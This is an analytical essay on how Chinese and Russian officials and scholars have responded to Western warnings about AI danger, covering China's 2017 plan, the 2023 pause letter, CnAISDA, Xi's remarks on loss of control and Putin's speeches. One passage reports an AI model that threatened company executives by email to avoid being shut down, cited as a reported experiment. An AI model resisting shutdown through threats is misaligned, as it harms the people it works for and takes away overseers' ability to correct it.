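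Public statements from China need careful interpretation. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, explains that experts generally avoid contradicting Communist Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message when told to. They can speak more freely on questions the leadership has not settled. Their statements in Chinese to Chinese audiences are particularly useful evidence, since these are unlikely to be a show for foreigners.

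### The 2017 plan

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It set targets for the core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan by 2020 and more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030.

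The text supports the idea that foreign activity spurred China on. The council wrote that AI had become "a new focus of international competition" and that the major developed countries were treating it as a strategy for competitiveness and national security, so China had to take the initiative. The council was responding to rivals' ambitions, and its reasoning does not depend on warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe.

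The council also listed changes in employment, violations of privacy, and challenges to law and international relations as risks, and it called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. It proposed to deal with these risks through regulation and ethical norms while developing the technology vigorously.

### AlphaGo and the American strategies

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*, a New York Times article republished by AI Business, reports that two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI said the result had a profound impact on the country's politicians, which they compared to the effect of Sputnik. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in China, where live video coverage was blocked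 at the last minute. The investor Kai-Fu Lee also compares AlphaGo's effect to that of Sputnik.

The comparison with Sputnik is apt because both the satellite and the matches were demonstrations. Chinese officials could see from the matches what the program could do, so they did not need to trust anyone's word about it.

In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) found that Lee Sedol's defeat at Go had prompted high-level seminars in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Influential strategists concluded that a program able to plan at Go might one day help commanders plan a war. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", when combat would become too fast for human decisions. At that point, as Lawfare observes, keeping people in some decisions could become a liability. The possibility that machines would outpace human judgement, which appears in many Western warnings, gave these officers a reason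 to prepare for such a war.

American strategy documents probably also had some influence. In October 2016 the Obama administration published reports on AI, including a national research plan. Axios' *China declares AI war with US* (2017) pointed out that a 58-page White House paper had preceded the Chinese plan by nine months. This timing fits the State Council's remark about other countries' strategies, though it does not show which documents the drafters used. The American reports did not warn of catastrophe, and one of them, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, advised that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy.

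The evidence of influence is stronger for the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy, which aimed to restore America's military advantage through technologies such as AI and robotics. According to a Hoover Institution paper, China's reaction to this strategy shaped how the PLA prioritised military innovation. Kania reports that the PLA feared a "technological surprise attack" and another "generational gap" between its forces and America's. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military's science and technology commission, warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted". This is a security dilemma, since a programme that Americans saw as preserving their lead gave Chinese officers a reason to move faster.

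However, Chinese interest in a national AI programme began before AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol:

- **May 2015:** The government publishes Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that covers robotics and intelligent manufacturing.
- **2015:** Robin Li, head of the technology company Baidu, starts to campaign for a national "China Brain" project.
- **March 2016:** AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol.
- **May 2016:** The government issues a three-year action plan for AI.
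- **August 2016:** A five-year science plan includes big data and robotics among its new "megaprojects".
- **October 2016:** The White House publishes its reports.
- **December 2016:** The engineer Pan Yunhe proposes a Chinese programme for "AI 2.0".
- **May 2017:** AlphaGo beats Ke Jie.
- **July 2017:** The State Council publishes its plan.

Kania thinks government policy may partly reflect Baidu's lobbying. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* points out that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the state set targets. Pan's *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016) bases its case for a new programme on China's social demands as well as on technical progress.

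*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) likewise emphasised domestic causes. Creemers placed the plan in a tradition of central planning, in which leaders identify the country's main problem and work down to the smaller ones they must solve. Leaders hoped AI would help with the cost of healthcare in an ageing country and with transport in large cities. Triolo and Graham Webster thought the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, was driving the plan in order to stay relevant. The ministry gained a new office to promote the plan.

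AlphaGo therefore probably got politicians' attention sooner and made them more ambitious, but China would very likely have adopted a national AI plan anyway. The match against Ke Jie could not have contributed much, because the State Council completed its long, detailed plan only about six weeks later.

### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause is the Western warning with the best-documented Chinese response. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who sits on a national committee on AI governance, signed the call. He explained his reasons in an interview with Shen (2023) for the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao*. He said AI companies were all moving into large models, but few explained how they would prevent the risks. He thought people were experimenting too early and too aggressively, and that six months would not be long enough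 to prepare. He also said AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change.

Other signatories had different concerns. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quotes one who hoped for better coordination between large companies but did not agree with everything in the letter. Alfonso Ngan, an engineering dean at the University of Hong Kong, said universities needed time to adjust their homework and examinations. Signing the letter therefore did not always mean that a Chinese signatory feared extinction.

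Zeng and his colleagues also surveyed 566 people across China in the week after the letter appeared. The results are in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023). About 27% supported the pause the letter proposed, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. About 31% opposed a pause, and 30% thought it would have no effect. Among people who worked on large models, 46% opposed a pause.

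Support for regulation was much higher. About 91% of respondents, and 81% of those working on large models, wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in services to society. Opponents of the pause argued that the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, that development and governance should proceed together, or that nobody would really stop. Some called the proposal "just a show". The published summary of their reasons does not mention the suspicion that Americans had written the letter to hold China back.

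The survey is a rough guide to informed opinion at the time. Respondents chose to take it online, 85% of them had used large AI models, and its lead author had signed the letter. But they were anonymous, so they had little reason to tailor their answers to foreigners, and they disagreed about the letter much as Western researchers did.

The media coverage also drew on Western arguments. In *AI experts disown Musk-backed GPT pause campaign citing their research* (2023), the state broadcaster CGTN relayed a Reuters report on four researchers who objected to how the letter had used their work. The Chinese cybersecurity news site Secrss was more sympathetic, publishing the letter and commenting that if even the makers of AI could not fully understand, predict or control it, the race might indeed be "out of control". The letter also carried a fake signature in Xi Jinping's name, as Asia Business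 Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reports.

The 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments gave Chinese companies little reason to change course. According to a South China Morning Post headline, the founder of Qihoo 360, a Chinese internet security company, shrugged it off. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) describes the call as addressed to "a very small pool of actors" able to train systems beyond GPT-4. Chinese developers, like Musk's new company, were still behind that level and could have complied while catching up, so their continued work does not show whether they believed the warning.

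In July 2023 the Chinese government issued rules for generative AI that were less restrictive than its earlier draft. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, link this change to the party's wish to revive growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. The timing is weak evidence that the letter prompted China to take advantage of a Western pause, because the labs did not pause and the government had economic reasons to loosen its rules.

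### Calls for an American Manhattan Project

Some American texts present the danger of AI as a reason to win the race, as Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* did in June 2024. That November, the congressional commission on China made a Manhattan Project for AGI its top recommendation. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* quotes the commission's call for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI and says the evidence behind it is thin.

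Public Chinese responses to either text are hard to find, though a Chinese strategist could easily conclude from the two that the Americans who feared AI most also wanted to build it first. Chinese officials very probably knew of the commission's proposal, since it headed a public report to Congress about their country, but how they read it is unknown. The complaint about race talk made at the 2025 Shanghai conference concerned a later document, the Trump administration's AI plan.

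China pushed harder on AI in early 2025, a few weeks after the commission's report. Singer and colleagues link this to DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January, which showed that a Chinese company could compete near the frontier. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, soon met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping, and the leadership urged businesses across the country to adopt AI. DeepSeek must have been working on R1 before the commission published its proposal.

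China also did not clearly copy the proposed goal of AGI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were aiming to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. One exception, mentioned in Daniel Fu's *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (2025), is a state-backed AGI programme directed by the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu. His Beijing institute opened in 2020, well before Aschenbrenner wrote. Zhu has also complained that the AI field is exciting on the surface but chaotic in substance.

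### Why Chinese commentators suspect American motives

Chinese state media are most suspicious of claims that *Chinese* AI is a threat, which differ from claims that AI could escape everyone's control. In Global Times' *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* (2025), a senior editor at the *People's Daily* compared such claims with the Cold War technology embargo, in which the United States and its allies used a body called CoCom to keep advanced technology from socialist countries, including China. The editor argued that Americans were again telling China which technologies it must not have, because they feared losing their lead.

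People's Daily Online (2026) made a similar case on 25 June 2026, three weeks after Anthropic's warning about recursive self-improvement. Li Yan, of a Chinese institute for international relations, said that some Americans portrayed China's AI industry as a security threat to justify containment and rally allies. Lu Chuanying, of Tongji University, said these campaigns also protected American companies' market share. The article criticised Anthropic for accusing Chinese firms of obtaining its data illegally, but did not discuss the company's warning.

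These commentators had some evidence for their suspicions. The American journalist Taylor Lorenz had reported in May that a group called Build American AI was paying for an influencer campaign that praised American AI and depicted Chinese AI as dangerous. But a paid campaign against a foreign competitor is weak evidence that people who think all advanced AI is dangerous, including their own, are insincere. In the same article, Zhang Linghan, a Chinese legal scholar, listed "potential autonomous risks" among the problems that cross borders, and Li called for cooperation with the United States.

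Scholars have applied the suspicion more directly to talk of existential risk. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a *China Daily* article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Dong (2025) asked why warnings of a shared danger had not produced cooperation. Dong argued that countries were competing to define the danger. Anyone can measure the effects of nuclear weapons, but people still disagree about whether the worst risk from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence. Whoever persuades others to accept a definition can influence which technologies they restrict and which experts they consult.

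On this account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models draws attention to Silicon Valley and makes its companies both "sources of danger and essential partners in control". Dong argued similarly that Europe emphasises ethics because it has experience of regulating data, and that China calls AI safety a global public good partly to challenge Western dominance. Companies, in Dong's view, likewise favour safety tests on which they do well.

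Dong does not deny that the risks are real, and calls for technical research and practical safeguards whatever definition people use. But the argument explains who gains from a definition better than it explains why people adopted it. American companies had built most of the leading systems, so anyone who sincerely feared the most advanced AI would have talked about those companies, whether or not this benefited them.

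Export controls made suspicious readings of Western warnings more common. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers examine an article in a Chinese security journal by Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, who saw leadership in AI as a tool for maintaining American hegemony. Arcesati notes that such pessimism had spread since Washington began restricting AI chip sales. Huang and Yao feared a world of AI "haves and have-nots", and recommended that China share models and training data with other countries to counter an American-led technology alliance.

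American restrictions also affect people who share the concern about safety. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), whose chairman, Huang Tiejun, signed the pause letter, is on a US trade blacklist. Chinese scientists who argue for trusting American warnings have to explain the blacklisting to their colleagues.

### Chinese scientists who give warnings of their own

In 2015, before AlphaGo's victory, Huang Tiejun wrote that a machine "superbrain" could surpass the human brain and improve itself. He was hopeful but admitted that people might meet either angels or devils. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on AGI safety that covered systems people could not interpret or control. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds parts of the paper confused but shows that its main concerns resemble those of Western researchers.

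In mid-2025 Huang overstated the pause letter's effect, claiming that it was the reason OpenAI had still not released GPT-5, although OpenAI had released other major models in the meantime. He took the warning seriously but did not want to slow the technology down. In the same interview, he said the right response to danger was to build stronger shields, not to blunt the spear.

Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, has given some of the starkest warnings. He told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In 2025, according to Fu, he warned of existential risk and cited an AI model that had threatened company executives by email to avoid being shut down. The case closely matches an experiment that Anthropic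 had just published. If that was his source, he accepted an American company's report about its own model as evidence of danger, though a suspicious reader might have dismissed it as publicity.

Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research, said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of machines only when machines became as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He was more worried about immediate harms such as deepfake fraud. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells technology for securing AI systems, so American critics who see a commercial motive behind every warning could see one behind his.

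Such fears are only part of Chinese scepticism about AI. Most of the critics Fu describes worry about hype, lost jobs or wasted money. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. A government could limit its spending for these reasons without accepting any warning about catastrophe.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

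In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a summit in Paris and presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Their account is the best evidence that foreign concern about AI influenced a Chinese decision.

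Chinese researchers had discussed catastrophic risk since the late 2010s, and in 2021 the science ministry published norms that called for AI to remain under human control. In May 2023 Zeng and other Chinese experts signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Chinese and Western scientists later issued joint statements. In November 2023 the British government invited China to a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the same time.

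Singer and colleagues argue that taking part in these events gave the subject legitimacy in China, and that the new institutes gave Chinese experts something to copy. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several panellists responded enthusiastically when the physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute. In July the party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute.

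The result was a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, BAAI and research groups under the industry ministry. At the launch, its members called for early warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, became its main public advocate. She accepted that future systems might be dangerous but defended China's open models against Yoshua Bengio's concern that releasing powerful models could lead to catastrophe, arguing that openness made problems easier to find.

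CnAISDA has much less capacity than the British institute, which started with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 staff. As of June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff or budget, and its website was only in English. Its main job was to represent China abroad. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

The people behind CnAISDA seem sincerely worried, but Singer and colleagues think the government supported them mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions. Without foreign institutes to talk to, Chinese scientists would still have studied AI safety, but they would have had much less reason to create CnAISDA. The invitation to Bletchley and the existence of the institutes probably did more to persuade Beijing than the warnings alone.

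Chinese companies also adapted a foreign idea. In 2024 Zhipu AI joined Western developers in promising to define risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry then produced its own commitments, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

### Xi on losing control

Chinese leaders' language has become more specific. In March 2025 China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, warned that AI might open "Pandora's box". In April the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI. Its official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

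In July 2026 Xi gave the main speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and referred to AI "loss of control" (失控). In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the event, Rebecca Arcesati calls this his first known mention of the risk for AI specifically. The speech came about six weeks after Anthropic had warned of the same danger, but the timing is weak evidence that the company influenced him, because he had already raised loss of control in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general.

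Specialists also disagree about what Xi meant. Arcesati notes that Chinese officials have long used "controllable" to mean several things, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She thinks Xi may be more worried that AI systems will behave unpredictably, but sees no clear sign that he shares Western researchers' concern about superintelligence. An essay in the party's leading theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested a broader idea of control that included preserving human judgement.

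Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, offers an explanation that does not depend on foreign warnings. When Chinese models were far behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as remote. Now that the models are close to the frontier, the dangers are more immediate, and a country that wants to lead on AI governance has to discuss them. Lu leaves open whether the change is opportunistic and whether it will lead to action.

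Xi's speech did not announce a slowdown. Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, expects stricter testing before release, but notes that Xi repeated China's commitment to open-source AI. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference.

### Did any warning make China speed up?

The table applies the four evidence questions to the events most likely to have made China develop AI faster. It includes demonstrations and restrictions so that readers can compare warnings with other causes.

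| Event | Did Chinese decision-makers know of it? | How did they read it? | Did a decision change? | Would they have acted anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's victories, 2016–17 | Yes | As proof of what AI could do | Probably, by bringing forward or enlarging the 2017 plan | Mostly |
| American AI strategies before the 2017 plan | Yes | As a bid for military and economic advantage | Probably, in military priorities | Partly |
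| Pause letter, 2023 | Very probably | Unknown; experts were divided | No known decision to speed up | Yes; companies were already building large models |
| *Situational Awareness* and the Manhattan Project proposal, 2024 | Probably, at least of the proposal | Unknown | No known decision | Probably |
| American chip controls, from 2022 | Yes | As containment | Yes, by adding urgency to work on domestic chips | Partly |
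| DeepSeek's R1, 2025 | Yes | As proof that China could compete | Yes, in a stronger push to adopt AI | Partly |

The evidence does not link either of the two warnings in the table, the pause letter and the 2024 texts, to a decision. There is stronger evidence that AlphaGo and R1 sped China up, because people close to the government or researchers who studied it connected them with particular policies. ChatGPT probably had the same effect. When Zeng complained in May 2023 that companies were all moving into large models, he was describing a rush that had followed ChatGPT's success.

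American chip controls gave Chinese leaders a practical reason to hurry, since a country that cannot rely on buying chips has to make them. But the goal of making chips at home predated the controls. In 2017 the State Council listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences was funding Cambricon, a start-up that designed AI chips.

This does not rule out private influence. A minister may have read *Situational Awareness* and asked for a larger budget. A dated memo that cited the text and recommended more spending would be good evidence. Until such evidence appears, the claim that a Western warning made China speed up is a plausible guess.

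Warnings could also have affected China indirectly, by persuading Washington to restrict chip exports. They cannot explain the first broad controls, which the United States introduced in October 2022, before ChatGPT or the pause letter, and justified mainly by China's military modernisation. They could more plausibly have influenced later rules, because Amodei and others cited the danger of powerful AI when arguing for tighter controls. When Amodei called for both tighter controls and a slowdown in September 2026, China had been subject to the controls for almost four years.

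## How Russian leaders and scholars have read Western talk of AI danger

Russia is a military rival of the United States but a minor competitor in AI. Chinese leaders began to name loss of control as a danger when Chinese models were close to the frontier. Russian companies have remained well behind it, but President Vladimir Putin has talked about threats from AI since 2017. He has usually meant the threat of somebody else owning the technology.

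### "The ruler of the world"

On 1 September 2017, Putin told Russian schoolchildren in a broadcast lesson that AI was the future of all humankind. He said it brought colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict, and that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world. He also said he did not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that if Russia took the lead it would share its knowledge, as it did with nuclear technology.

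Three days later Musk responded on Twitter that he thought competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He said an AI system might start the war itself if it calculated that striking first was the most likely way to win.

Musk's warning was a reaction to Putin's remark, so it cannot have prompted it. American analysts quoted the remark for years as proof of a race. Putin had probably heard earlier Western warnings, which had been in the news since 2014, but he did not mention them. China's plan to lead the world in AI, published six weeks before he spoke, is at least as likely to have influenced him.

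In May 2019 Putin repeated the claim in slightly different words, saying that whoever secured a *monopoly* in AI would rule the world. That October he signed a national AI strategy running to 2030. The strategy aimed to make Russia one of the world leaders in AI and connected this goal with technological independence. It acknowledged that "strong" AI, able to think and adapt as people do, could have both good and harmful consequences, but it did not propose slowing development.

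Nothing in this record ties the strategy to Musk's reply or to any other warning of catastrophe. Putin had asked for a national AI programme in his address to parliament in February 2019, nine days after President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI. That order may also have made little difference, because China, the United States and several European countries already had AI plans and Russia would very likely have wanted one too.

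### The answer to the pause letter

Putin gave his clearest answer to Western calls for restraint on 24 November 2023, eight months after the pause letter. He was speaking at AI Journey, an annual conference run by Sber, Russia's largest bank. Pomozova and Litvak (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, report that he answered calls for a moratorium on generative AI and AGI by saying it was impossible to prohibit technological development. He proposed instead that Russia become "one of the world's most conducive jurisdictions" for AI.

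If Putin had the pause letter in mind, he was answering a stronger proposal than the letter made. Its six-month pause would not have held up Russian developers, because they were still behind GPT-4. Statements by other Russian officials about the letter are hard to find, so Putin's answer has to serve as the government's.

Putin focused instead on the danger of a Western monopoly on AI. Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) reports that he warned against allowing one and complained that some Western search systems and models ignored or "cancelled" Russian language and culture. In Asharq Al-Awsat's headline, *Putin to Boost AI Work in Russia to Fight ‘Dangerous’ Western Monopoly*, "dangerous" refers to the monopoly.

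His hosts stood to gain from this argument. Sber had launched its own chatbot, GigaChat, in April 2023, and a government that distrusts foreign models is more likely to buy a domestic one. But Putin had talked about monopoly for years before GigaChat launched.

Putin also promised a much more ambitious strategy, and he approved a revised version in February 2024. According to Pomozova and Litvak, it states that the spread of ethical norms "should not hinder the pace" at which Russia develops and adopts AI. The decision followed a Western warning and went against it. But Russia had been working to its first strategy since 2019, and ChatGPT had given every government a reason to update its plans, so the calls for a moratorium probably affected what Putin said more than what he did.

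### Russia at the United Nations

Russian diplomats heard warnings about AI in person in July 2023, when the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the subject. The invited speakers included Jack Clark of Anthropic and Zeng Yi, the Chinese scientist who had signed the pause letter. Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's deputy ambassador, questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI. He said the subject needed a professional, scientific discussion that might take several years, and that specialised bodies had already begun it.

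Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under a convention on conventional weapons to debate autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In a paper for the 2017 talks, Russian diplomats argued that civilian and military systems use the same technologies and are hard to tell apart, and that the talks should not restrict the benefits of autonomous technology. Russia has also argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and has opposed a new treaty.

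Russia prefers to discuss autonomous weapons in specialised bodies such as the Geneva talks, where decisions need consensus and Russia can therefore block an agreement. It has no veto in the General Assembly, which passed a resolution in December 2023 stressing the urgent need to address the challenges of autonomous weapons. The vote was 152 to 4, and Russia voted against.

Russia's position on these weapons is poor evidence of what Russian officials think about losing control of advanced AI. Russia held that position before the warnings of 2023, and an army fighting a war with large numbers of drones has its own reasons to resist limits on them.

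### AI ethics as a contest over language

In *Russia in Global Affairs*, a Moscow foreign policy journal, Natalia Pomozova and Nikolay Litvak offer a fuller Russian account of why states that agree about the danger do not cooperate. Pomozova teaches at the Russian State University for the Humanities and Litvak at MGIMO, the university attached to the foreign ministry. They think military power is still the basis of international competition and AI cannot yet change this, but that AI has become important in "discursive competition", a contest over whose language and values others adopt.

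They do not regard the danger as a Western invention. They treat a rogue AGI that subjugates humanity as the most catastrophic kind of speculation, but list the possibility of AI escaping human control among the technology's "increasingly frightening results". They also distinguish harm that people deliberately build into a system from destructive decisions the system makes unintentionally. They write that until researchers can explain how such systems reach their decisions, nobody can guarantee that a military AI will obey its commanders.

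Pomozova and Litvak argue that states have not agreed on common rules, despite sharing a danger of this kind, because restraint could slow a country's growth and each government fears that its competitors would gain from a verification system. They point out that the international meetings and declarations of 2023 led to no binding treaty, or even negotiations on one. They cite the COVID-19 pandemic as a precedent, since China and the United States blamed each other even though no enemy was behind the threat.

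Their main evidence is a comparison of official texts, in which they say similar wording hides different aims. Documents from the United States, the European Union, China and Russia all endorse safety, human rights, transparency and human oversight, often in almost the same words. American and European documents also stress inclusivity and gender balance, but Russian and Chinese ones do not. They find that the United States, Europe and Russia emphasise superiority in AI, while a 2022 paper from the Chinese foreign ministry refers to "the common well-being of all mankind". They interpret the Chinese paper as a bid for leadership in AI ethics.

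Their comparison is uneven because it sets a Chinese diplomatic paper on ethics beside a Russian strategy for developing AI, and a development strategy naturally contains more about competition. China's 2017 development plan was openly competitive. The comparison, like Dong's similar argument, is also better evidence of who gains from a way of talking about AI than of why they adopted it.

Pomozova and Litvak call Russia's ethical regulation of AI "unimpressive so far" and describe the country's policies as late and mostly reactive. They cite one 2023 index that put Russia 19th in AI infrastructure, about 30th in human resources and 39th in research, and another that ranked its government 38th in readiness for AI. They add that qualitative studies rate Russian specialists more highly, especially in military research.

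They propose that Russia compete over values. It could form "ethical coalitions" with like-minded countries and present itself as wary of ideology in AI, in contrast to Western developers who, they say, distort data for the sake of diversity. But they also report that Putin wants traditional culture, as expressed by Tolstoy, Dostoevsky and Chekhov, to regulate technological progress. That is hard to reconcile with being wary of ideology, since a model trained to reflect Russian values would be no more neutral than one trained to reflect American values.

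### From sovereign models to shared rules

Over the following year, Putin spoke about foreign AI in more military terms. In November 2025 he called for a national task force to coordinate work on Russian generative models. Bryanski (2025), in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, reports that Putin considered these models vital to sovereignty because language models could influence the views of entire nations. At a Kremlin meeting in April 2026 he linked AI to national defence. He wanted Russia to handle every stage of developing and training its main models without relying on foreign software libraries, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026).

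That autumn he also began to sound more like Westerners who warned about AI. On 1 October he told the Valdai Club, a forum for foreign policy specialists, that the world should agree on rules for AI in good time. According to Life.ru's *«Последнее слово — за человеком»* (2026), his reason was that the technology was developing too fast for anyone to predict the consequences. *Тупиковый, мрачный и антигуманный* (Antipov, 2026) reports that he also warned of "digital totalitarianism" in the same speech.

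Putin met President Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said afterwards that the three had discussed threats from AI, according to *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026) in Парламентская газета, the Russian parliament's newspaper. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the meeting was mainly about nuclear weapons and produced no major deal.

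Kirill Dmitriev, a Kremlin envoy, responded directly to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Reports of Putin's speeches that autumn, however, do not link the speeches to that call or to any other Western warning.

### The speech of 26 November 2026

A week after Shenzhen, Putin returned to AI Journey. *ИИ вышел на качественно иной уровень автономности, заявил Путин* (2026), from the state news agency RIA Novosti, quotes him as saying that AI had reached a qualitatively different level of autonomy. He said that models that had only answered questions a couple of years earlier were becoming the brains of agents that planned their own work, used other devices and corrected their own mistakes.

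He then warned that such systems could endanger Russia in particular, and said the country must not end up in a position where outsiders "press a button, and everything stops working", or secretly use a program for their own ends. Коммерсантъ's *Путин* (2026), from the business daily Kommersant, reports that he compared this with the foreign partners who "simply left" and put Russian enterprises in a difficult position. He also said that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly suggests them to millions of people and shapes their consciousness. Russia, he concluded, should control the safety, quality and behaviour of its own models. He asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training them, and proposed that the state and private companies work in partnership to build data centres quickly.

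Putin also said that AI could multiply people's mistakes and malicious acts as well as their abilities, and that incidents involving it had already risen several times over. Specialists were calling October 2026 "black October" because of a sharp increase in cyberattacks that used AI, according to Рутковская (2026), in *Путин*. Putin wanted limits on what AI agents could do without a person. But he also wanted Russia to develop AI without excessive bans, according to *Путин напомнил о «черном октябре», говоря о регулировании ИИ* (2026), from the business news outlet RBC. He proposed extending the national strategy to 2036, according to Шилова (2026), in *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта». Главное*.

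Russian outlets disagreed about whether Putin had repeated or revised his most famous claim about AI. Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро — Путин* (2026) reports that he warned again that the leading countries in AI would rule the world, and quotes him as saying he had talked about this ten years earlier. РБК's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) reports that he had revised the claim and now thought that even the newest models did not guarantee superiority, which required people and autonomous systems to work together.

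The two outlets may each have reported part of the same passage. On this point, Infox.ru directly quotes only his reminder that he had said it before, and speakers often recall an old claim before revising it. РБК describes the revision itself, which it is unlikely to have invented, so its account is more likely to be complete. Without the full wording, it is unclear how far he retreated from the old claim.

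A revision would also suit Russia's position. Russia has little chance of building the best model, so it has good reason to say that the best model is not decisive and that skill in using AI matters more. An American or Chinese strategist who took the revised statement as evidence that Russia no longer cared about the race would be ignoring the rest of the speech.

Small differences in reporting can also change a warning's meaning. The headline of РИА Новости's *ИИ может стать еще более мощным оружием в руках человека, заявил Путин* (2026) uses the word *оружие* (weapon), but in the body Putin calls AI a more powerful *орудие*, an instrument for creation or harm.

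### Fear of dependence and fear of the technology

Putin's policies are a better guide to his priorities than the number of dangers he lists. Since 2019 he has mostly funded domestic models and kept rules light, as a leader would who mainly feared dependence on foreign AI. If he mainly feared losing control of AI, he would want limits on Russia's most capable systems as well as on foreign ones. Owning the model protects Russia from a foreign supplier, but a Russian agent could escape its operators' control just as an American one could.

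The proposed limits on agents are the main exception, and they may become more important. Putin justified protection against AI by pointing to cyberattacks that had already happened, much as Chinese politicians had reacted to AlphaGo. Fear of the technology also extends beyond the Kremlin. On the day of the speech, РБК reported in a headline that Patriarch Kirill, head of the Russian Orthodox Church, saw the approach of the apocalypse in AI's development.

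Russia's weakness in AI explains part of this reading. Like any developer far behind the leaders, Russia can assume that its own systems add little to the risk. It must also expect to rely on other countries' models if it fails to build its own. Many Western companies left Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which gave Putin reason to think that a foreign supplier might cut the country off, whatever he believed about American hegemony.

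But Russia's weakness in AI alone would have given him a reason to welcome a moratorium, which could have helped the country catch up. He rejected the idea anyway. He may have thought that nobody would stop, or that a rule written for American laboratories would later bind Russian ones. The European Union also trails the United States in AI, yet it has chosen some of the world's strictest rules for the technology. Sanctions and the war probably explain more of Russia's fear of dependence than its place in the AI rankings does.

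## One warning heard by several audiences

When a company issues a public warning, its competitors, its investors, its own government and foreign governments all hear it, and each knows that the others are listening. Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk has only one listener, so it leaves out how a second might affect what the first believes. When Dario Amodei called for AI to slow down in September 2026, he had to persuade American companies, the US government and eventually the Chinese government, which wanted very different things from him.

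### A model with two listeners

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) considered a sender who knows which of two states of the world is true and two receivers who do not. Each receiver chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the true state. The sender also cares what they choose. The sender's statements have no direct effect on the sender's payoff, and nobody can verify them.

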